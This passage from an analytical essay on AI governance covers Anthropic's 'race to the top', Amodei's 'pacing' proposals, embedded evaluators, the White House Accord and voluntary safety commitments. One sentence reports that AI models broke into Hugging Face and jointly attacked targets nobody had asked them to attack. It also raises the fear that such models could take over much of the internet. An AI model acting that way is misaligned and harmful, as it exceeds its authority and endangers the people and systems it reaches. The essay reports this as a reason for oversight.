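Different governments keep choosing the same experts, which is a less obvious problem. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, chaired a working group on the European code and reviewed the California report. Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair of the European code. Anka Reuel of Stanford also worked on both texts, and Marta Ziosi, another vice-chair of the code, has since written about carrying out California's law. The overlap is understandable, because few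 people know both the technology and the law well, and it helps the rules fit together, which companies want. But legislators should give agreement among the three documents less weight than three independent opinions, and if this small group has overlooked something, several jurisdictions may overlook it at once.

### Industry money

Much of the expertise also depends on the industry's money. Companies employ many of the leading researchers and fund a good deal of university work. Li is again an example. The title page of the California report lists her under Stanford and does not mention that she was also running World Labs, a start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047.

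The usual reply, which is largely true, is that a panel without any such ties would lack people who know how companies build frontier models. The ExxonMobil case also suggests that industry scientists can do good work, since the company's forecasts were sound even though it deceived the public. It therefore matters a great deal whether researchers or the companies that pay them decide what gets published. But money also affects research before publication, because people tend to study questions they can get funding for. A field that depends on AI companies may produce excellent work on making models useful and too little on whether some models should exist.

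Disclosure helps, but readers still have to guess how much to discount what an expert says. SB 1047, which did not become law, would have gone further by barring every member of its Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. It would still have reserved one seat for someone from the AI industry. That was a sensible compromise, because a person can know the industry without owning part of those companies.

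Public money would address the problem earlier by giving researchers an alternative to the companies. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably belong to the University of California. The plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it. The law also lets the university accept private donations for the cluster, so some of the money could still come from AI companies.

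## Companies that claim to lead by example

Most leading AI developers published safety frameworks before California required them to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the term "race to the top" for his theory of how such practices spread through the industry without a law. This theory is his main justification for building frontier AI while warning of its dangers.

### The race to the top

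Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic set out to reduce the risk from every company's models, not only its own. It would publish safety techniques that rivals could adopt, and analyses of risk that would help the public to oversee the industry. It would also behave responsibly enough to attract the best researchers, so that other companies felt they had to match it. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. The argument needs four premises:

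1. Outsiders can see when a company holds back for the sake of safety.
2. Skilled staff and customers reward it for doing so.
3. Rivals therefore copy the practice.
4. The safety gained in this way outweighs the danger of having one more leading company in the race.

Axios has described slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma. Two companies would both rather slow down together than race each other. But if one slows down, the other gains by pulling ahead, and if one races, the other loses by slowing down. So both race, and both get the result they like less. Amodei is in effect claiming that restraint also brings a company recruits, customers and good press, which the dilemma leaves out. If those are worth more than the lead it gives up, the company should slow down even when its rival doesn't.

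### Recruits, customers and copying

Amodei's evidence comes mostly from recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that when a few have done so, those companies have almost always become much more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the idea but points out that people who want a job at Anthropic know what reasons to give, so rivals may get an exaggerated impression of what matters to recruits. Jacob Coxon's career only partly supports Amodei, since Anthropic's reputation for safety attracted him but did not keep him there.

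Amodei claims only that the same thing "sometimes" happens with customers, which is probably right. A business will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, because the business gets the benefit. It has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe, since everyone shares that benefit whether they pay or not. Competition for customers should therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, but do much less to reduce the dangers that worry Amodei most.

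There is some evidence that other companies copied Anthropic. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had also asked the companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only pressure on them.

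A document is also fairly easy to copy. Anthropic did something a little harder under its policy in February 2025, after safety staff warned Amodei that the upcoming Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, says that he delayed the release for almost a week of tests, while rivals were preparing their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful. The episode shows that the policy could delay a product by a few days, but not what he would have done if the tests had gone badly.

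### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department a year later was a much harder test. The department had a contract with the company worth up to $200 million and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

Zvi reports in *AI #157* that by late February 2026 the Pentagon was close to taking one of two extreme measures. It could use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to cooperate, or declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which would drive away other defence contractors. It chose the second, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, which suspends the government's measures until the court decides the case. Zvi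 calls her opinion scathing in *AI #162*.

Anthropic could have avoided this by accepting the department's wording. The contract was a small part of its business, but the supply-chain label put much more at risk, and the company kept its limits after it knew what the department was threatening. Publicity seems an unlikely motive, because nobody could have known in February how the public or the courts would react.

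It is less clear whether other companies followed Anthropic's example. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, which are close to Anthropic's limits. But it also accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected, which allowed all lawful uses. On a strict reading of the contract, OpenAI undercut Anthropic, though a more generous reading is that Anthropic's stand had made some limits normal and that OpenAI might otherwise have asked for none.

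The public did reward Anthropic, at least briefly. That weekend Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. People knew about this restraint because the two sides were quarrelling in public. Most decisions to hold back a model are made inside a company, and customers would not hear of them.

### The speed added by another leading company

Amodei admits that his theory has a built-in tension, because a company at the front has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

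METR, the independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as quickly as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that most of the acceleration probably came from using AI to do AI research. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones.

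METR's finding doesn't settle whether Anthropic has made the world more dangerous. Amodei compares the present risk with the risk in a world without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. In that world, many of Anthropic's researchers would presumably have stayed at OpenAI or gone to Google, and much of its investors' money would have followed them. The field might have moved only a few months slower. But these companies compete for leads of about a few months, so Anthropic's defenders can't dismiss a speed-up of that size as trivial when Anthropic caused it.

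Mowshowitz makes a more damaging objection, which is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards good practice. He argues that this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's best practice is still far from adequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less well. In that case Anthropic could stay slightly behind the frontier and keep part of its influence while doing less to speed up the race towards superintelligence. Amodei doesn't estimate how much weaker the effect would be, although the case for being at the front depends on it.

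Companies that claim to lead by example also set an example by building the technology. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, calls this "tractability washing": if the company that worries most about AI is still building it, others will conclude that the problem must be manageable and that they can build it too. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, quotes his remark but believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere. Both could be right, because a sincere company may well reassure others more than a cynical one would.

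### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for slower AI development. He had thought that pausing AI in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models by studying the weak ones of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had worked together to attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of the same kind could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

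He used "pacing" to mean slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up, while training continued. His plan had three steps, each depending on different people.

The first step was for every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, badges and company laptops. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require the other companies to do the same.

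The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. This bound nobody until the companies agreed, and Amodei warned that some forms of agreement would need government help. Competition law is the obvious obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less.

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons, and perhaps later agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. He also thought that American companies should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese ones.

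In September, then, the plan bound only Anthropic, and it bound Anthropic to let people watch, not to slow down.

### How rivals responded

The heads of three competing companies supported Amodei within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, but they did not all support the same thing.

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an interview from July in which he had suggested that companies review one another's models before release. He had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that he had a commercial reason to be friendly, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that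 he linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry standards body, which would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

Sam Altman went furthest, agreeing that companies needed to pace the frontier and saying that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. This departed from OpenAI's position in June, when it had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By October he was telling staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and that he hoped others would follow, though Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026) found technology suppliers who did not expect a slowdown. In November OpenAI announced what Zvi's *AI #197* describes as "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

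This is the best example of copying in Amodei's favour, because a named rival publicly adopted a specific practice and then acted on it. But Altman agreed within hours, far too quickly for recruitment to explain it. Elections in which AI was becoming an important issue were less than two months away, and members of Congress were demanding action. The threat of a law probably influenced him more than the competition for staff. If so, Anthropic's example was still useful, because it gave a worried rival something definite to agree to.

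### How much the evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators are supposed to let outsiders see whether AI companies are showing restraint, but their first months had mixed results. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on the study of how fast its models were improving. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence because it was proprietary and might help competitors speed up their own research. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the redactions left outsiders unable to check the conclusion. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully given evaluators that kind of access, since both have trade secrets to protect.

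Amodei compared the evaluators with the officials who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, says this is the wrong comparison. Banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and they can face large fines over what the supervisors find. Karpf instead compares METR with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company.

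The comparison with Andersen is unfair to METR in one way, because Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's losses, whereas METR published a finding that many readers considered alarming. But Karpf is right that evaluators have little power to punish companies. An evaluator who finds a broken promise can do little except tell the public, and only if the company doesn't redact the finding. Telling the public is still useful while people are paying attention.

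### The November measures

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. He had originally asked companies to coordinate voluntarily while they waited for laws, and he now outlined what he thought a federal law should contain:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would disclose serious incidents.
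2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block those that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. Government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

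Amodei also announced that Anthropic had, on its own, already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into making models more capable, though alignment and security research could start immediately. Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

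Within hours, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own essay, in which they asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. They gave no number for the limit and did not say who would enforce it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) counts Google DeepMind as the third company to ask for strict limits that day.

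Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, tried to estimate the effect of the training delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

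Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers for six weeks, but its researchers keep working. Anthropic continued smaller-scale experiments, which Amodei expects to make up for part of the delay, and it will use what it learns from them in the model when training starts. The delay therefore hardly changes when somebody first builds a dangerous system, which is the date that matters for the world.

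By the same method, the 14-day wait looks more useful than the longer delay. Lifland estimates that if the wait stayed in force while AI took over more of the research, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The wait probably has more effect because it applies to each new model, whereas the training delay happens once. All these figures are very uncertain, as Lifland admits, and they come from a group that wants a much stronger policy, in which AI research would pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Still, the group had no reason to exaggerate the effect of the 14-day rule, which it called "non-negligible".

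### Ethics washing

Critics have long suspected that companies talk about ethics to avoid regulation. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Ben Wagner argued that ethics was becoming the easy alternative to law, because a company could choose its own principles and nobody could enforce them. He proposed tests for telling serious commitments from empty ones, including whether outsiders take part, whether anyone independent oversees the result, and whether the company explains how its promises relate to the law.

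The philosopher Thomas Metzinger concluded that industry was cultivating ethical debates to buy time and put off effective laws. He had belonged to a group of 52 experts who wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission, published in 2019. He worked on a list of "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI, such as building lethal autonomous weapons or scoring citizens. Other members objected to the phrase, and the final guidelines used only the phrase "critical concerns". Five years later, the European Union passed its AI Act, which bans some kinds of social scoring but excludes military uses. The debate therefore did not prevent a law, though it may have delayed one.

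Elettra Bietti agreed that companies misuse ethics but thought some critics had overreacted. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she defended moral philosophy as a way of examining what people and companies ought to do, while accepting that it can become too abstract and too comfortable for those in power. Her defence seems right, if incomplete. Anyone who says that Anthropic has no right to impose a risk on the public is making a moral argument, which would carry no weight if all such arguments were just public relations.

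The simple charge of ethics washing fits Anthropic badly, because Amodei asks for binding rules and writes that letting large technology companies regulate themselves is not enough. He also opposes a federal law that would generally stop states from going further, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. On Wagner's tests, Anthropic explains well how its promises relate to the law but does worse on independent oversight, because METR's access depends on the company's permission.

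But a company can ask for strong rules in public and weaker ones in private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but detailed blog post, describes a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was showing to members of Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, possibly including parts of California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the language on state laws. Amodei's essay six weeks later asked for much stronger rules. The company may have changed its mind, or the draft may have been only what it thought Congress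 would pass. The next bill it supports will be better evidence of its position than the draft or the essay.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, thinks the rules themselves are the danger. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". After Amodei's second essay, he said this would work through fixed costs such as audits and evaluators, which a large company can absorb and a small one can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A rule can therefore both make the industry safer and protect its leaders from competition.

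Amodei usually replies that the laws Anthropic supports exempt smaller firms. The main duties in New York's RAISE Act, like those in California's SB 53, apply only to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether these exemptions spare them the burden. A start-up that builds on a large company's model may have to supply paperwork so that the large company can comply, and one that hopes to grow has to plan for reaching the threshold.

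Sacks's explanation also fits some of the five proposals better than others. It fits evaluators and audits well, because they are fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. It fits the waiting period less well. That rule applies only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it should fall hardest on whichever company is ahead, and a company that only wanted to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to choose it.

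A slowdown could also save frontier companies money. They spend enormous sums on computing because their rivals do, and if all of them slowed down together, they could spend less and keep their existing customers. TRT Haber's *ABD'li şirketlerin yapay zekayı "yavaşlatma" çağrılarının perde arkası sorgulanıyor* cites a US Congressional Research Service analysis of 28 September, which records commentators' claims that a joint slowdown could raise profits and support share prices. Some critics call such a slowdown a "soft cartel". The analysis doesn't endorse these claims, but they are a good reason to have a government, not the companies, set any common limit.

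Karpf also believes that Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Sacks. He notes that Amodei wants every company to do the testing that Anthropic already does, and Karpf himself wants regulators to be much harsher. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that companies would slow themselves down if the law held them liable whenever their products hacked somebody. The same suspicion of Anthropic's motives can therefore support fewer rules or tougher ones, so people have to look at what the rules would do to choose between them.

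### The share sale

Anthropic published its September essay while preparing to sell shares to the public. The company raised $81 billion on 19 November, the largest such sale on record. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Altman, by contrast, said on the day of the first essay that OpenAI would not sell shares that year, because it had too much safety work to do. This may have been a small sacrifice. OpenAI's finance chief had told staff a month earlier that a sale could come as early as 2027, so the company may just have confirmed its existing plan.

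Tech Trenches suggests that Anthropic's warnings tend to appear near its product launches and financing, though its author admits he can't prove that anyone timed them. A company that launches something every few weeks will have a launch close to almost anything it publishes. More interestingly, the blog found that Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. The prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, since safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with its rivals. Outsiders never saw the original training schedule and can't check the new one. But a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the prospectus is better evidence of a real delay than the essay.

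Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the second essay, when funds that track a major share index had to buy them. The shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, and investors had known about the delay for a month, so the rise doesn't show that they saw the delay as good publicity.

### Which acts were costly

Defenders of Anthropic can answer all these suspicions by pointing to what it has given up. Anybody can publish an essay, so outsiders learn little from one about whether its author means it. A sacrifice is better evidence when a company that only wanted to look responsible would not have made it.

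The company's refusal to drop its limits for the Defense Department passes that test most clearly. It also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The estimate is his own, but a company that delays its best product for four months in such a close race must lose something.

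The training delay probably cost less, since Anthropic went on releasing models. Zvi's *AI #195* lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the month of the share sale. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This less noticed part of the same announcement may prove more expensive than the delay, because skilled engineers are among the scarcest resources these companies have. Evaluators could check whether the engineers really change jobs and stay in the new ones.

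Musk and Hassabis gave up nothing by making their endorsements. Anthropic gave up some privacy by admitting the evaluators, but it kept control over what they could publish. It also lost a few days to the week of tests in 2025. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it gives up anything by waiting 14 days, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

Acts that require a company to sacrifice something are the best evidence that it is sincere, but rivals also have the most reason not to copy them, which is a problem for the race to the top. OpenAI agreed to admit evaluators within hours, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI signed a contract. Example seems to work best for precautions that require little sacrifice or help to sell the product. Amodei came close to accepting this in his second essay, where, after six years of trying to lead by example,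 he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

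## What a voluntary promise binds, and how such promises have been kept

Two months before he wrote that, Amodei had signed a voluntary commitment himself. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord is 308 words long, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, an AI Central blog post that accuses the companies of writing their own rules.

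### The Accord's text

The Accord describes four layers of controls and audits, in wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
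2. An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

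Whether this is a promise at all depends on its verbs. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, examines the wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The key sentence begins "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. A company could truthfully believe this and never hire an auditor. Government lawyers would have insisted on "will" or "shall", and the official finds "will" only where the companies agree to hold meetings.

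That reading is slightly too harsh. The Accord's last sentence says that, whether or not the law requires these controls and audits, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". In ordinary English that is a promise, but it has no date and lets each company decide which controls count as "robust".

It also left out most of what outsiders would need to judge compliance. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document sets no penalty and names no supervising agency. It doesn't define auditors' qualifications or independence, require anyone to publish the results, or specify what the board committee should do if an auditor finds something serious. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*). According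 to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that the text also never mentions pacing, which several of the signatories had endorsed about two weeks earlier.

Some accounts overstate what the companies promised in the Accord. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that they committed to placing outside experts inside their development process. The published wording asks only for an external auditor or evaluator. Someone who visited twice a year would satisfy it, but would see far less than an embedded expert.

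Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was at the White House that day but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, although Microsoft had signed a similar set of promises in 2023.

The government has since supplied some dates. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, which agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same day, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadlines are an improvement because they make it clear whether a company has kept its promise to hire an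 auditor. The standards are a smaller improvement because the companies will write them.

By law, a CFIUS agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord's third layer could make a company's conduct verifiable, but only by its own board. Whether the Accord meets the other three requirements depends on what the companies and the government do next.

### What "morally binding" can mean

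Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is 'Morally Binding', Urges Tech Giants To 'Self-Police'* describes "morally binding" as meaning, in practice, a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. This fairly describes what might happen to a company that breaks its word, but the obligation itself doesn't depend on that pressure. Someone who borrows £20 from a friend still owes the money when the friend has forgotten the loan and there is no pressure to repay it.

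A promise creates a duty to somebody in particular. If I promise to drive you to the airport, you can release me from the promise, or complain if I don't turn up. My neighbour may think badly of me for not turning up, but he has no claim on me and can't release me. So what the Accord morally binds its signatories to do depends partly on whom they promised.

One possible recipient of the promise is the president, who signed the document with the companies. If they owe the four layers to him, he can excuse them whenever he likes, and critics of the Accord have no standing to object. But Trump did not talk as though the companies had promised him anything. Sanger reports that he said of them, "They're really going to be policing each other."

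That suggests the companies promised one another. Each may have signed partly because the others did, which would give it a complaint against any that cheats. But people who make a promise only to each other can also agree to drop it. Two restaurants that promise each other to keep their kitchens clean could later agree to stop without wronging each other, though they would wrong their customers.

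The promise was most plausibly made to the public, since the Accord speaks of developing technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", and so aimed partly to reassure them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind by giving this kind of assurance. Someone who deliberately leads others to expect him to do something, knowing that they want the assurance, must do it unless they release him or he has some special justification. On this view, neither Trump nor the other five companies could excuse a signatory from its promise.

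The companies' promises may have reassured hardly anybody. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that polls find people very sceptical about AI. If nobody believed the companies, they may have created no expectation to disappoint. I doubt that this frees them from their promises, since a borrower with a terrible record still owes the money he promises to repay, but it does affect who has the strongest complaint.

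 A legislator who postponed a bill because the companies had signed relied on their word, and so did the voters that legislator represents.

The promise also adds more to some duties than to others. Companies already had a duty not to let their models break into other people's computers, but they had no such clear duty to hire an outside auditor or set up a board committee.

A company under pressure will look to Scanlon's "special justification" for a reason to break its promise. It may say that it never agreed to keep the promise while a competitor broke the same one. The Accord's closing commitment contains no such condition, but the argument is tempting because being the only company to keep a promise can be expensive.

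### A promise between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, promise to finish certain safety tests before using a new model. If both keep the promise, each gets a benefit of 6. If both break it, each gets 3, because they race and make more mistakes. If only one breaks it, that company gains a lead and gets 8, while the other gets 2. In each cell of the table, company A's benefit comes first.

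| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A breaks** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Each company gets 6 if both keep the promise and 3 if both break it, so both prefer that it be kept. But A does better by breaking it whatever B does, getting 8 rather than 6 if B keeps it and 3 rather than 2 if B breaks it.

Now suppose that breaking the promise has a moral cost, m, such as the discomfort of managers who dislike lying or the loss of staff who resign over it. Somebody also detects a breach with probability q and imposes a penalty, F. A company that breaks the promise while its rival keeps it then expects 8 − m − q × F. Keeping is stable, meaning that neither company gains by being the first to cheat, when:

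6 ≥ 8 − m − q × F

which rearranges to:

m + q × F ≥ 2

The moral cost and the expected penalty must together at least equal the 2 that a company gains by cheating. If the managers feel no moral cost and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the penalty must be at least 2 ÷ 0.25 = 8, which is everything the company would earn if it cheated. A moral cost of 1 would halve the required penalty to 4.

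Audits raise q, but if F is zero then q × F is also zero, so even a perfect audit would leave a company as willing to cheat as no audit. The penalty needn't be a fine, since losing customers or having the board dismiss the chief executive would also count. But someone outside management has to learn of the breach and act on it, and the Accord guarantees only that the board committee will hear of it.

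Trump's phrase is a bet that m is large. The bet has some basis, because people often keep promises that nobody can enforce. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg ran an experiment in which one participant could take $14 and leave an anonymous partner with nothing, or take $10 and give the partner a five-in-six chance of $12. Without communication, 44 per cent chose the generous option. When they could first send the partner a message, which many used to make a promise, 67 per cent did. But these participants were individuals giving up $4, and each knew that the decision was theirs alone. In a large company, the person who signed the promise may not be the one who decides to skip a test.

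The problem is worse when one company has stronger scruples than the other. If breaking the promise is a moral loss of 2 for company A and no loss for company B, and nobody imposes penalties, A keeps the promise and B breaks it. A ends up with 2 and B with 8. A would have got 3 if neither had any scruples, so A is worse off because of its scruples, and B gains a lead.

Promises are easier to keep when the companies face each other repeatedly, as they do here. Suppose each keeps its promise until it catches the other cheating, and then never keeps it again. If every breach is detected, neither company gains by cheating as long as each values the next round at least 40 per cent as much as the present one. If only a quarter of breaches are detected, that threshold rises to about 73 per cent. In this setting an audit can work without an official penalty, provided that rivals see the result. The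 threat of losing a rival's cooperation fails if one round might decide the race, because a company that expects to win outright has little reason to care about that cooperation afterwards.

### The 2023 White House commitments

President Biden's administration tried the same method three years earlier. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate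 change.

These promises were more detailed than the Accord's but still limited. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies promises about particular models only to those "overall more powerful" than the company's most advanced existing model. It also states that the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, but doesn't specify whose regulations. California and the European Union now regulate some of the same things, so a company could argue that its promise has expired, though a customer outside those jurisdictions, in Texas for example, might reasonably disagree.

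The change of president left the commitments in place but reduced the number of people paying attention to them. In March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. Anthropic said it still stood by them and would put a reference back.

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They developed a detailed scoring scheme from the eight commitments and used it to score all sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with eleven scoring zero.

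The study measures what outsiders can verify, so a company that scored zero on protecting its weights may still have had good security and kept it quiet, sensibly, to avoid helping thieves. The study also can't show that the promises caused the good conduct, since OpenAI might have tested its models anyway. Still, after two years the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, and no company had been penalized for the rest.

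Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge and has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies, told Sanger that the administration had recognised that voluntary pledges "alone would not be enough". Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump revoked.

### The Seoul commitments and later scorecards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a promise that was much stronger in one way, and four others joined later. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

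By late 2025 twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Elon Musk's xAI issued a draft in time for the summit and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

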